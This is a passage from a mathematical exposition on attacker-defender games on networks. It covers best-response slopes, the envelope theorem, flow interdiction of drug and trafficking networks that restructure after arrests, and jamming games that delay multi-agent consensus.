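The attacker usually has no formula for r, but can get its slope from the defender's first-order condition. At an interior best response, a small change in defence doesn't alter the loss, so L_d(a, r(a)) = 0. This holds for every nearby attack, so the left side stays at zero as a changes, and its derivative is zero too:

L_da + L_dd · r′(a) = 0, which gives r′(a) = −L_da / L_dd.

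The implicit function theorem guarantees that r exists and has this slope near the point if L is twice continuously differentiable, the best response lies in the interior of the defender's options, and L_dd is not zero. At a minimum with nonzero curvature, L_dd is positive, so the slope has the opposite sign to L_da. If a stronger attack makes an extra unit of protection more valuable, L_da is negative and protection rises with the attack. If the defence has several components, L_dd is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives. It must be invertible, and its inverse replaces the division.

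Fiez and colleagues use this formula to update the leader's choice step by step. Zenati, Muir and Youcef-Toumi (2026), in *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm*, use it to state the conditions for a differential Stackelberg equilibrium and warn that methods built on it can be sensitive to poor conditioning. If the defender's loss is almost flat in d, L_dd is close to zero, and a small error in estimating it can greatly change the estimated slope.

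The interior condition fails when the follower reaches a limit. *Equilibrium in the Canonical Stackelberg Triopoly via Response Functions* (2026) gives a market example in which three firms choose their output in turn. If the leader produces x, the second firm's best output is 18/7 − 3x/14 when x is below 12, and zero otherwise. The slope changes from −3/14 to 0 at x = 12, so the best output has no derivative there. Similarly, a defender's best response has no derivative at the point where the defender has just withdrawn the last protection from a link.

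A constraint that always binds is easier to handle. In *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026), the follower chooses probabilities, which must sum to one. The proof first adds a small smoothing term to the follower's objective, which makes the best response unique. The smoothed objective approaches the original as the weight on that term shrinks to zero. The proof then applies the implicit function theorem to the follower's optimality conditions, which include a multiplier, an extra variable that represents the value of relaxing the constraint.

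### A worked case

Suppose an attacker jams a link with power a, which does damage a. Protection at level d removes ad of that damage but adds d² to the defender's loss, so the total loss is L = a − ad + d². Setting L_d = 2d − a to zero gives the defender's best response, r(a) = a/2. The slope formula also gives a slope of 1/2, because L_da = −1 and L_dd = 2.

The attacker's payoff is U = a − d − a²/2, where the last term is the cost of power. This isn't a zero-sum game. The myopic attacker sets d to zero, maximises a − a²/2, and chooses a = 1. The defender responds with d = 1/2, so the attacker earns 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. An attacker who anticipates the response maximises

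U(a, a/2) = a/2 − a²/2.

The attacker's best choice is a = 1/2. The defender responds with d = 1/4, and the attacker earns 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. An attacker who ignores the response earns 1/8 less. In the total derivative, the direct term is 1 − a and the indirect term is 1/2 × (−1) = −1/2, so the two cancel at a = 1/2.

The attacker has to know how the defence changes with the attack, not just what the defence will be. A myopic attacker who correctly forecasts d = 1/2 but treats it as fixed still chooses a = 1, because the direct term 1 − a doesn't contain d.

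If the response were r(a) = sa for some s between 0 and 1, the anticipating attack would be 1 − s and would earn (1 − s)²/2. The myopic attack would earn 1/2 − s, which is s²/2 less, so halving s would cut the loss to a quarter. Ignoring a weak response loses little here because the payoff is nearly flat around its maximum.

The indirect term must contain the payoff's sensitivity to the defence. *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* prints a total derivative that uses the sensitivity to the attack instead, possibly because of a misprint. In the worked case, that version would be (1 − a) + (1 − a)/2, which is zero at the myopic attack, a = 1.

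### The envelope result

In a smooth zero-sum game U equals L, so U_d equals L_d, which is zero at the defender's interior best response. The indirect term is therefore the slope of r multiplied by zero, and

dL(a, r(a))/da = L_a(a, r(a)).

Economists call this the envelope theorem. A proof from the University of Arizona uses a firm that sells at a given market price. When the price rises, the firm changes its output, but at the optimum a small change in output barely changes profit. Profit therefore rises at the same rate as if output had stayed fixed.

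The result doesn't require a smooth response. The University of Toronto's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* gives an example in which the best choice is the absolute value of a parameter, which has a corner at zero. The best achievable value is zero for every value of the parameter, so its derivative exists even at the corner, and the envelope formula gives it correctly. *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) proves that the formula holds for any set of choices wherever the best achievable value is differentiable.

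Anticipation still matters in zero-sum games, because the direct term has to be evaluated at the right defence. A myopic attacker uses L_a(a, d0), and an anticipating attacker uses L_a(a, r(a)). In the earlier example of an attacker who divides jamming power between two links, the loss was x² − 4xy + y² and the defender's response was y = 2x. The direct term is 2x − 4y. With no response (y = 0), it equals 2x, so a myopic attacker moves further from an even split. At y = 2x it equals −6x, so an anticipating attacker moves back towards an even split.

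The response also affects the curvature of the attacker's payoff. Differentiating L_a(a, r(a)) with respect to a gives L_aa − L_da²/L_dd. The subtracted term can't be negative at a minimum where L_dd is positive, so the response either lowers the curvature or leaves it unchanged. In the jamming example, the curvature is 2 with the defence fixed and 2 − 16/2 = −6 with the response. For larger changes, the inequality from Sah and Zhao gives the same conclusion.

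Adding a cost that depends only on the attack, such as the price of jamming power, leaves U_d at zero, so the indirect term is still zero. The term is also zero when the defender divides a fixed budget B among several links. If one more unit of budget would reduce the loss by λ, then at the optimum an extra unit on any link in use saves the same amount λ, so moving protection between those links has no first-order effect. If the attack also shrinks the budget, for example by disabling repair crews, the indirect term is −λ · B′(a), which is positive for the attacker because B′(a) is negative.

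### When the defender is indifferent

The envelope formula needs more care when the defender has several best responses. Suppose the defender sends traffic over the faster of two links, each with a delay of 1 millisecond, and the attacker can shift delay from one to the other, making the delays 1 + t and 1 − t. At t = 0, both links are best responses. If traffic is on the first link, the direct term is +1, which suggests that raising t will slow the traffic down. But the defender then moves the traffic to the second link, and the delay falls to 1 − t. Lowering t also reduces the delay, so t = 0 is the attacker's best choice.

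Sah and Zhao state that when a player chooses among whole numbers and has two best choices, the best achievable value has a derivative if and only if the direct term is the same at both. Otherwise it has different slopes on the left and right. In the example, the loss is 1 − |t|, which has slope +1 to the left of t = 0 and −1 to the right.

The same mistake has occurred in machine learning. In adversarial training, an inner player looks for the input changes that most increase a model's error, and an outer player adjusts the model to reduce that worst-case error. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample to a published corollary of Danskin's theorem, the version of the envelope result for such problems. Even with an optimal inner solution, an arbitrarily small step following the gradient can increase the worst-case error.

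### The same effects in economics

Economists have studied the indirect effect as a motive for investment. In Princeton University's *Strategic Commitment in Two-Stage Games*, a firm chooses an investment K, and then it and a rival choose how aggressively to compete. The direct effect of K on the firm's profit is the effect K would have if the rival couldn't see the investment. The strategic effect comes from the rival's reaction. The effect through the firm's own later action is zero by the envelope theorem.

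The sign of the strategic effect depends on whether the investment makes the firm tougher or softer, and whether the rival responds to toughness by backing off or fighting back. The notes' names for the four combinations come from *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984).

| Rival's reaction to aggression | Investment makes the firm tougher | Investment makes the firm softer |
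|---|---|---|
| Backs off | Top dog: invest more | Lean and hungry: invest less |
| Fights back | Puppy dog: invest less | Fat cat: invest more |

"More" and "less" are relative to the level that the direct effect alone would justify. An attacker on a network usually has no later move, so the relevant comparison is with the left column, where the attack itself is the aggressive act. The worked case resembles the puppy dog because protection grows with the attack and hurts the attacker, who therefore chooses 1/2 instead of 1.

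If the defender instead gave up on badly jammed links, the same attacker would attack more than the myopic amount. With the response r(a) = 1 − a/2, the attacker's payoff would be 3a/2 − 1 − a²/2. The best attack would be 3/2, with a payoff of 1/8, whereas the myopic attack of 1 would again yield 0.

Unlike in a zero-sum game, the firm's profit depends on the rival's action even when that action is optimal for the rival, because the rival maximises its own profit rather than the negative of the firm's.

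### How the response changes the choice of target

The most familiar reason to change targets is that the defender can undo some damage faster or more fully than other damage. Suppose a server has one link to a group of 4 nodes and another to a group of 3. The operator can repair the first link in one day, but the second runs under a river and takes five days to repair. A myopic attacker cuts off the 4 nodes, which causes 4 node-days of lost service, although cutting off the 3 nodes would have caused 15.

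A response can also leave the defender better off than before the attack. Suppose a relay feeds an outlet that takes 4 units of flow. Another outlet could take 7, but the relay's operator looks for new outlets only after losing one. An attacker who removes the first outlet immediately stops all 4 units, but the operator then connects the second and sends 7. In *Interdicting Restructuring Networks with Applications in Illicit Trafficking*, Kosmas, Sharkey and colleagues (2020) construct a network of this type in which an attacker who can reach only certain nodes should attack none of them.

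This can't happen in a zero-sum game if the attack never reduces the loss under a fixed defence and the defender optimises over the same options before and after. Writing a0 for no attack,

L(a, r(a)) ≥ L(a0, r(a)) ≥ L(a0, r(a0)).

The first step holds because the attack doesn't help a network whose defence stays fixed, and the second because r(a0) is the best defence when there is no attack. In the example, the attack opens up an option the operator didn't have or wasn't using. An analyst who finds that an attack strengthens a network should therefore check what kept the defender from making the improvement earlier.

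An attacker may also attack one target to draw a limited defence away from another. Suppose a fixed link connects a hub to a branch of 6 nodes, and the operator's only movable link connects the hub to a second branch of 2 nodes. The attacker wants the 2 nodes offline but can cut only the link to the 6. If the operator did not respond, the cut would leave the 2 nodes online, so a myopic attacker sees no reason to make it. But the operator wants to keep as many nodes connected as possible, so it moves the link to the larger branch, which takes the 2 nodes offline.

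All of the attacker's gain is indirect, which is possible only because the players count different things. When both count total damage, diverting the defence can limit how much the defender recovers, but it can't add to the direct effect. Defence is similarly scarce in the sensor network of Mailhot and colleagues, where the defender can keep only one added link active, so a link added in response to a new attack replaces the one added after the last.

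Finally, a change may be so conspicuous that the defender corrects it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes a defence that deletes links between nodes with a low Jaccard similarity, because attackers tend to link dissimilar nodes. This similarity is the number of features two nodes share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Suppose an attacker can add one link to an account with the interests film, jazz and chess. If the defender did not respond, a link to an account interested in golf and tax would be worth 3 to the attacker, and a link to one interested in film, jazz and rowing would be worth 2. The similarities are 0 and 2/4, so a defender who deletes every link with a similarity below 0.1 removes the first link and keeps the second. An attacker who ignores this response would choose the first link and gain nothing, when the second would have gained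 2.

The defender in this example follows a fixed rule, which may not be a best response and may also delete honest links between dissimilar people. The attacker's loss from ignoring the response is still well defined, because it requires only that the attacker know r. In *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*, too, an attacker who anticipates the defender makes less conspicuous changes.

Ignoring the defender's response can make an attack much less effective on real data. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) tested defences for neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, including on a citation network. Attacks designed with the defence in mind reduced accuracy significantly more than the attacks researchers routinely used, which ignored it. Almost none of the earlier papers proposing such defences had tested them against attacks designed this way, so their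 estimates of robustness were too optimistic. A defence can do well against a myopic attack even if a better attack within the same budget would have defeated it.

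## Attacks on networks that can be rebuilt

When police arrest a drug dealer, the supplier may recruit another. A plan for arrests that ignores this has the same weakness as a graph attack that ignores the defender's response. In models of these cases, the attacker is a police force or a social service, and the defender is the criminal network, which sees who has been removed and then reorganises.

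### Rerouting flow

In maximum-flow interdiction, a form of network interdiction, the operator sends as much flow as possible from a source to a sink through arcs with limited capacity. The attacker removes arcs within a budget, and the operator reroutes the flow through the remaining arcs. The model also covers removing a node, such as a person or a place, because the node can be split into an entrance and an exit joined by one arc with the node's capacity. *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics* (2026) cites work on removing arcs dating back to Richard Wollmer's 1964 article.

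A cut is a set of arcs whose removal leaves no route from source to sink, and its capacity is the sum of theirs. The largest possible flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut, which is the bottleneck Harris and Ross looked for in the Soviet railways. An attacker who can remove b arcs can therefore take each cut in turn, subtract the b largest capacities that the attacker is able to remove, and choose the cut with the smallest remainder:

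flow after the best attack = min over cuts C of [ capacity of C − the b largest removable capacities in C ].

Suppose a supplier serves three distributors, who serve five dealers. The left and right distributors can handle 7 units each and supply the same three large dealers, who can sell 7 each. The middle distributor can handle 11 units but supplies only two small dealers, who can sell 4 each. The network carries 22 units, 14 through the large dealers and 8 through the small ones. The large dealers could sell 21, so 7 units of their capacity are idle.

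If the network can only reroute and the police can arrest one dealer, their best target is a small dealer. Arresting one reduces the flow from 22 to 18, while arresting a large dealer leaves it at 22 because the distributors shift their sales to the other two large dealers. The formula gives the same answer. The smallest cut consists of the left and right distributors and the two small dealers, with a capacity of 22, and removing a small dealer reduces its capacity to 18. The five dealers form another cut with a capacity of 29, and removing a large dealer reduces its capacity to 22.

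### Opening new links

This network is a version of an example by Kosmas and colleagues, with the middle distributor's capacity chosen for illustration. Their model gives the defender a second power, which is to open new arcs after the attack. The attacker solves

min over y in Y of [ max over z in Z(y) of F(y, z) ],

where y lists the arcs removed, z lists the arcs opened, and F(y, z) is the largest flow through the resulting network. Y contains the attacks within the attacker's budget. Z(y) contains the sets of new arcs that the defender can open after attack y.

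The defender's options depend on the attack because only someone who has lost a contact may look for a new one. Kosmas and colleagues justify this restriction by describing a closed market, in which people avoid dealing with strangers until an arrest disturbs their own business. In the example, a distributor may open one link to another dealer for each dealer lost, and the defender cannot open more links in total than the number of arrests.

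| Dealers arrested | Flow after rerouting only | Flow after the best new links |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 22 |
| One small | 18 | 25 |
| One large | 22 | 22 |
| Two small | 14 | 21 |
| One small, one large | 18 | 18 |
| Two large | 15 | 15 |

If the police arrest a small dealer, the middle distributor replaces that dealer with a large one and can use the 7 idle units. The flow rises from 22 to 25. If they arrest a large dealer, the idle capacity disappears and the flow stays at 22. Arresting a large dealer is therefore better than arresting a small one, but no better than arresting nobody. If the police could reach only the small dealers, they would do best to arrest nobody.

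The warning against arresting small dealers applies only when the police can make one arrest. Arresting both small dealers reduces the flow to 21, slightly below its original level, but arresting two large dealers reduces it to 15. If the police ignore new links when planning, they choose the two small dealers and expect a flow of 14, but the actual flow is 21.

### When new links cannot raise the flow

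Kosmas and colleagues use the minimum cut to identify new arcs that can't help the defender. Given a maximum flow, a spare path is a route along which the operator could push more flow, either by using free capacity or by cancelling flow already sent the other way. The source side of the cut contains every node that a spare path from the source can reach, and the sink side contains all other nodes, including the sink. Three lemmas cover the cases in which adding one arc leaves the maximum flow unchanged, and the last row of the table follows from the standard method of increasing a flow.

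| Start of the new arc | End of the new arc | Effect of adding it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sink side | Either side | None |
| Source side | Source side | None |
| Source side | Sink side, with no spare path to the sink | None |
| Source side | Sink side, with a spare path to the sink | Flow rises |

A new arc can raise the flow only if it completes a path with spare capacity from source to sink. An arc that starts on the sink side can't do this because extra flow can't reach its starting node. An arc between two source-side nodes can't either, because extra flow could already reach both nodes, and if either had a spare path to the sink, the original flow would not have been the maximum.

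In the example, arresting a small dealer leaves the middle distributor with 7 units of free capacity, so that distributor is on the source side. The large dealers have 7 units of free capacity between them and a spare path to the sink. The new link connects the distributor to the large dealers and raises the flow from 18 to 25. If a large dealer is arrested instead, the left and right distributors are already working at capacity. Extra flow can't get through them, so any link they open starts on the sink side and doesn't increase the flow.

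If every available arc starts on the sink side of the cut or joins two source-side nodes, the defender cannot raise the flow by opening them. None of these arcs crosses from the source side to the sink side, so the cut's capacity stays the same.

Arcs that cross the cut to a dead end need more care, because a second new arc may lead out of the dead end. One version of the theorem by Kosmas and colleagues excludes a second arc that starts exactly where the first one ends, but this condition is too weak. Suppose the only existing arcs run from A to B and from C to the sink, so the flow is zero. Opening an arc from the source to A doesn't increase the flow by itself, and neither does opening one from B to C. Opening both completes a route from the source to the sink, even though the first new arc ends at A and the second starts at B. A safe condition has to rule out new arcs from every node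 reachable from the dead end by a spare path.

The defender can't recover any of the lost flow if no new arc crosses a minimum cut of the damaged network. If no new arc crosses a minimum cut of the original network, the defender may recover some or all of the lost flow but can't exceed the original level, because the attack can't have increased that cut's capacity.

An example about sex trafficking illustrates the second case. Kosmas and colleagues let flow represent the coercive control that traffickers exert over victims, an interpretation they call preliminary. Two traffickers each control three people, the most they can, so the flow is 6. Two victims leave, and the flow drops to 4. Each trafficker then recruits one new person, and the flow returns to 6. The traffickers have now exploited eight people instead of six, but flow doesn't capture this added harm because it measures only the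 control they hold at one time. If a social service had also protected the two recruits, the flow would have stayed at 4.

For drugs, the argument relies on earlier work by Malaviya and colleagues, which found that the minimum cut of a city's drug network tends to lie between dealers and users. A dealer who finds a new user adds an arc across that cut. Kosmas and colleagues conclude that arrests at this level won't affect the overall prevalence of trafficking, and that the mathematics confirms what criminologists had observed. The theorems support a weaker claim, because they identify arcs that can't raise the flow, and the new arcs between dealers and users aren't among them. How much flow returns depends on the number of replacements and the capacity of each.

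### Simulated drug networks

To measure the recovery, Kosmas and colleagues generated five city-level drug networks, each with six tiers and 200 users, following a procedure by Malaviya and colleagues. They drew the possible new arcs at random between neighbouring tiers. The defender could open at most six of these arcs, and each person could gain at most one new contact above and one below. They tested ten police budgets, from 50 to 140, which measure effort because senior people took more effort to remove. The police also had to remove some of a person's subordinates before removing that person, as investigators often work their way up an organisation.

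One variant added recruits from outside, with the numbers of potential new users, dealers and safe houses each equal to 20% of the existing number. Another variant allowed people to move between organisations and to be promoted, which meant taking over the contacts of an arrested superior. The researchers also tested a requirement that the police remove at least one leader from the top two tiers of the two largest organisations, both with and without promotions and moves.

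In every network, the anticipating plan left less flow than the myopic plan once the defender had opened new arcs. The myopic plan is the best one against a defender who can only reroute flow, so its forecast of the remaining flow was too low. The flow left by the anticipating plan also exceeded that forecast, but in most cases by less than half as much. For example, if the myopic plan's forecast was 40 and the actual flow was 60, the anticipating plan would typically leave less than 50.

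A larger budget could even lead to worse results for police who ignored the defender's response. In one network with promotions and moves between organisations, the myopic plan left more flow with a budget of 140 than with 130. This can't happen to an attacker who anticipates the response, because they can always leave part of the budget unused.

The next table averages the flow under the anticipating plan over the five networks. Before any arrests, they carried 114.4 units on average.

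| Version of the model | Budget 80 | Budget 100 | Budget 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arcs among existing members | 41.0 | 23.5 | 2.5 |
| Outside recruits as well | 49.8 | 33.7 | 5.4 |
| Promotions and moves between organisations | 41.0 | 23.8 | 2.5 |
| Existing members only, one leader must go | 50.8 | 29.9 | 4.3 |
| Promotions and moves, one leader must go | 57.9 | 38.5 | 9.5 |

At a budget of 100, outside recruits raise the remaining flow by about 10 units, and the police would need a budget between 110 and 120 to make up the difference. This is the value of preventing recruitment in the model, and Kosmas and colleagues recommend investing in communities for that reason. The model doesn't include the cost of prevention, so it can't be used to judge whether the money would do more good in prevention than in extra arrests.

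Promotions make almost no difference until the police have to remove a leader. The optimal plans mostly stay within the bottom three tiers, up to the safe houses, so they create few senior vacancies. The defender also rarely uses all six new arcs. The main limit on rebuilding is the rule that ties new contacts to lost ones.

### Should the police ignore people who are easy to replace?

The optimal plans in the drug study still remove mainly people who are easy to replace. With a large enough budget, they stop nearly all the flow, even when recruits are available. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that arrests at the bottom have no effect. In the model, the police have to make other arrests before they can remove someone more senior, and the same effort reduces the flow more when they spend it lower down. Kosmas and colleagues suspect that lasting damage requires removing more senior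 people, but they acknowledge that their optimal plans don't do this. Forcing the police to remove a leader raises the average flow at a budget of 80 from 41.0 to 50.8. An extra requirement can never help the attacker, so some increase was expected, but the size of this one shows how much effort removing a leader diverts from more effective arrests.

The result also depends on who may form new links. Suppose the middle distributor in the earlier example had been free to deal with a large dealer from the start. The flow would have been 25 before any arrest. Arresting a small dealer would leave it at 25, and arresting a large one would reduce it to 22, so the police would now gain from arresting a large dealer. The closed market therefore allows an arrest to backfire, but it doesn't change the best target in this example.

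The model assumes that both sides know the whole network, including links that don't exist yet. Kosmas and colleagues point out that investigators rarely start with such knowledge. In the example, police who know every current sale but don't realise that the middle distributor could approach a large dealer will arrest a small dealer and raise the flow by 3. If a distributor mistakenly picks a poor replacement, the flow will be lower than predicted, so the prediction is an upper limit as long as the police have listed every link that could form.

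Finally, the game allows only one attack and one response. If the police can arrest one dealer now and another later, their best plan is to arrest a large dealer each time. The flow stays at 22 after the first arrest and falls to 15 after the second. Police who judged the first arrest by its immediate result would think it useless. If they arrested a small dealer first, the flow would drop to 18, recover to 25 when the new link opened, and fall only to 18 after the best second arrest.

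### Attacks and repairs that take time

*Multi-Period Max Flow Network Interdiction with Restructuring* (Kosmas, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) extends the model to several periods. Arrests and new links each take a set time to come into effect, and the defender maximises the total flow over all periods. Earlier multi-period models of maximum-flow interdiction let the defender reroute flow but not add links.

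The delays can change whether an attack is worthwhile. Suppose the arrest of a small dealer takes effect in period 3 and the replacement link opens in period 6. The flow is 22 in the first two periods, 18 in the next three, and 25 from then on. The arrest reduces the total flow by 12 units over periods 3 to 5 but adds 3 units in every later period, which cancels the reduction by the end of period 9. Police would therefore make the arrest if they count results over eight periods, but not if they count over ten.

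The multi-period paper applies this to sex trafficking within one country. The researchers decided which links might form by analysing transcripts of meetings with qualitative researchers and an advisory group that included survivors. For instance, a relative or friend may take over from an arrested trafficker, or a trafficker may put one victim in charge of others after the previous manager has gone.

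Removing victims from a trafficker's control also lowers the cost of arresting the trafficker, down to a fixed minimum, because the victims' cooperation helps the police build a case. Helping a victim who is easy to replace can therefore be worthwhile even if a recruit restores the flow, because it brings the trafficker's arrest within the budget. The original drug model is similar in that arrests at the bottom make it possible to arrest those above.

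Another variant adds a second attacker, such as a social service, that can help victims leave and protect people at risk of recruitment. In tests on synthetic networks, Kosmas and colleagues found that preventing recruitment may matter as much as removing current participants. The model assumes that the two attackers share one plan and know each other's actions, which the researchers concede may be unrealistic.

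The game covers several periods, but each side plans only once. The attacker chooses all removals at the start, the defender sees this plan and chooses all new links, and both plans then run to the end. The police therefore can't base their next arrest on how the network has rebuilt.

Recent research on criminal networks favours that kind of adjustment. AlphaGalileo's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks?* describes a December 2025 study by Casper van Elteren, Vítor Vasconcelos and Mike Lees, who recommend replacing single large operations with continuing ones that monitor how a network changes. *Opportunistic Organization of Illicit Supply Chains* (2025) simulates criminals who follow behavioural rules and finds that interactions within groups make supply chains considerably better at adapting after enforcement. In the models by Kosmas and colleagues, by contrast, the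 defender always finds the best response. Simulated behaviour may be closer to how people act, but it doesn't give the police an optimal plan or a limit on how badly a plan could turn out.

Repeated enforcement also fails if each round just moves the traffic elsewhere. ASU News' *Research shows cocaine trafficking adapts to law enforcement efforts* (2019) describes a simulation, led by Nicholas Magliocca, in which cocaine smugglers found new routes in response to interdiction. Trafficking spread over a larger area, and enforcement had little success in keeping the drug out of the United States. A model with a fixed list of possible new links would not capture this spread if the list left out routes smugglers had not yet discovered.

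## Cutting and restoring links over time

In the drug and trafficking models, an arrest is permanent and the network finds a way around it. Jamming a radio link works only while the jammer keeps transmitting, and the defender can overcome it by sending a stronger signal. Jamming and strengthening the signal both use energy, so the players have to decide how long to act as well as where.

### A jamming game with limited energy

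*Dynamic Resilient Network Games with Applications to Multi-Agent Consensus* (Nugraha, Cetinkaya and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that communicate over a network. Each round of the game starts with all links working. After a fixed wait v, the attacker may jam some of them. After a further wait w, the defender may restore some of the jammed links by raising the transmission power. When the attacker stops jamming, all links work again, so the round ends and the next one starts at once. If the attacker doesn't jam anything, the round ends after both waits.

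Jamming a link uses α units of the attacker's energy per unit of time, and restoring one uses β units of the defender's. Each player starts with κ units of energy and gains ρ units per unit of time, so by time t a player can have used at most κ + ρt. An attacker with E units of energy can therefore jam m links for at most E/(αm − ρ) units of time, and this maximum falls as m increases.

The players care about how well the network holds together. The usual measure, edge connectivity, is the smallest number of links whose removal would disconnect the network. It is zero for every disconnected network, whether in two pieces or ten, so Nugraha and colleagues extend it. Their generalised edge connectivity equals edge connectivity if the network is connected, and otherwise equals minus the number of links needed to join the pieces. For example, a network in three pieces has a value of −2.

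Let c(m, j) be the value when the attacker jams m links and the defender restores j of them, with both choosing the links optimally. The players can compute each c(m, j) before the game by solving a small max-min problem. The paper's example has four agents in a ring, with a fifth link across one diagonal.

| Links jammed | None restored | 1 restored | 2 restored | 3 restored | 4 restored | 5 restored |
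|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | | | | | |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | | | | |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | | | |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | | |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| 5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Two of the agents have only two links each, so the attacker can isolate one of them by jamming two links, which lowers the value from 2 to −1. Jamming a third link does not lower the value further, because the two remaining links still leave the graph in only two pieces.

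The result depends on which links stay down as well as how many. Two links stay down if the attacker jams two and the defender restores none, or if the attacker jams three and the defender restores one. The value is −1 in the first case and 1 in the second, because the defender can choose which link to restore. The paper prints 1 for five links jammed and four restored, but the definition gives 2, since the defender can use the same choice to leave the diagonal down and restore the whole ring.

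### When to attack and when to stop

Suppose the attacker jams m links for a time S, and the defender restores j of them for a time T. The attacker's payoff and the defender's loss are

U = −c(m, 0)(S − T) − c(m, j)T − αmS,

L = −c(m, 0)(S − T) − c(m, j)T + βjT.

The first two terms are the same for both players. The game isn't zero-sum, because each player also pays for energy.

Backward induction starts with the defender. Restoring j links gains c(m, j) − c(m, 0) per unit of time and costs βj. If the cost exceeds the gain for every j, the defender does nothing. Otherwise the defender restores links until the energy runs out or the attack stops. One link can raise the value by at most 2, from −1 to 1, so a defender with β above 2 never restores links.

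The attacker earns −c(m, 0) − αm per unit of time while the defender is inactive, and −c(m, j) − αm during a recovery. Jamming that leaves the network connected always has a negative payoff, so every worthwhile attack disconnects the network. Because these rates are constant within each phase, the attacker does best to stop either just before the defender acts or when it runs out of energy.

With two agents and one link, the value is 1 when the link works and −1 when it doesn't.

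| Outcome | Attacker's cost α | Defender's cost β |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Above 1 | Any |
| Attack until the energy runs out, no recovery | At most 1 | Above 2 |
| Attack that stops just before the defender can act | At most 1, but above 1 − 2T/(S − w) | At most 2 |
| Attack that continues through the recovery | At most 1 − 2T/(S − w) | At most 2 |

In the last two rows, S is the longest attack the attacker can sustain, and T is how long recovery would last during that attack. The threshold comes from comparing the attacker's payoff from stopping after the delay w, which is (1 − α)w, with the payoff from continuing to the end, which is (1 − α)S − 2T because each unit of recovery time reduces the attacker's payoff by 2.

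Suppose α is 0.5, the delay is 1 and the attacker can jam for 9 units of time. If the defender has enough energy to restore the link for 1 unit, the attacker earns 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 by continuing and 0.5 by stopping after 1 unit, so it continues. If the defender can restore the link for 3 units, continuing earns 4.5 − 6 = −1.5, so the attacker stops after 1 unit. The prospect of a recovery shortens the attack from 9 units to 1 without the defender using any energy. A myopic attacker would jam for all 9 units and earn 2 less.

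This result depends on the model counting connectivity against the attacker only while the jamming lasts. If a working link counted against the attacker for all 9 units, stopping early would give a payoff of 0.5 − 8 = −7.5, and continuing would be better. On the other hand, an attacker who stops can soon attack again. With the waits that Nugraha and colleagues use in their simulations, 0.1 before an attack and 0.3 before a recovery, an attacker who repeats the short attack keeps links down three quarters of the time, until energy runs short.

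The attacker can also deter recovery by jamming more links, so that reconnecting the network takes more energy than it is worth. In the four-agent network, suppose α = 0.3, β = 1.6, the recharge rate is 0.29 and the attacker has 1 unit of energy in store. If the defender did nothing, jamming two links would earn the attacker 1.29 and jamming all five would earn 1.24, because the smaller attack lasts much longer. But after an attack on two links, the defender gains 2 per unit of time by restoring one of them, which uses 1.6 in energy. After an attack on all five, the defender must restore three links to reconnect the network, which gains 4 but uses 4.8, so the defender doesn't respond. An attacker who anticipates this jams all five links, provided the defender has enough energy to make the smaller attack unprofitable.

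### How much jamming delays agreement

Nugraha and colleagues apply the game to consensus by averaging, in which each agent continuously moves its value towards the values it receives from its neighbours. If the network is connected, all the values converge. The agents count as agreeing once the largest and smallest values differ by at most ε.

Jamming delays agreement but can't prevent it. All links work for at least the wait v in every round, and this shrinks the spread by at least some fixed fraction. A certain number of rounds, N, is therefore enough. The waits in these rounds take at most N(v + w). Since jamming even one link uses α units of energy per unit of time, the total jamming time up to time t is at most (κ + ρt)/α, where κ and ρ are the attacker's. Adding the two and solving for the time gives

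time to agreement ≤ [αN(v + w) + κ] / (α − ρ).

The bound doesn't depend on the defender's energy, so it holds even if the defender never restores a link. It is also very loose. In simulations on the four-agent network, agreement took 1.04 units of time without jamming and 1.54 against an attacker with a starting energy of 0.5 and a recharge rate of 0.3. Against a stronger attacker, with a starting energy of 5 and a recharge rate of 0.39, agreement took about 4 units, while the bound is at least 516.

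The attacker jammed all five links in both simulations. Nugraha and colleagues explain that this forces the defender to restore more links at once, so the defender's energy runs out sooner. The defender restored no links against the weaker attacker, and its energy accumulated. Against the stronger attacker, the defender briefly reconnected the network in the first round.

In another comparison, four agents who were all linked to each other agreed sooner than four agents in a line. Disconnecting the fully linked network requires cutting more links, which takes more energy, so the attacker could not continue an attack past a recovery. It therefore stopped each time the defender was about to act.

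### Planning beyond the current round

Neither player in this game plans beyond the current round, although energy spent now is unavailable later. Suppose that in the hub example the defender has only enough energy to restore one link, and the attacker jams the link to B (3 nodes) in one round and the link to A (5 nodes) in the next. Because the defender considers only the current round, it restores the link to B and then loses the 5 nodes of A. If it planned for both rounds, it would save its energy for the link to A and lose only the 3 nodes of B.

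In *A Rolling Horizon Game Considering Network Effect in Cluster Forming* (Nugraha, Cetinkaya and colleagues, 2023), both players work out their moves for the next h steps by backward induction, carry out the first few, and then plan again from the new situation. The attacker can jam links with a weaker signal that the defender may overcome, or with a stronger one that the defender can't overcome but that uses more energy per link.

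The later game replaces generalised edge connectivity with the sum of the squared group sizes minus the square of the total number of agents. The two measures can rank attacks differently. Under the new measure, splitting seven agents into groups of 4 and 3 scores 16 + 9 − 49 = −24, while splitting them into groups of 5, 1 and 1 scores −22. The attacker wants a low score, so it prefers the first split under this measure but the second under generalised edge connectivity, where the scores are −1 and −2.

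Players may also differ in how far they look ahead, as in *Cluster Forming of Multiagent Systems in Rolling Horizon Games with Non-uniform Horizons* (Nugraha, Cetinkaya and colleagues, 2023). The player with the longer horizon can solve the problem that the other will face later. The player with the shorter horizon may mispredict the other's moves and waste energy, for instance when the defender tries to restore links that the attacker hasn't jammed or has jammed with the strong signal.

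### Adding a link after a node falls

In the sensor network of Mailhot and colleagues, the attacker captures a sensor and the defender then adds a link. If J(f, a) is the damage from capturing node f when the defender has added link a, one round of the game is

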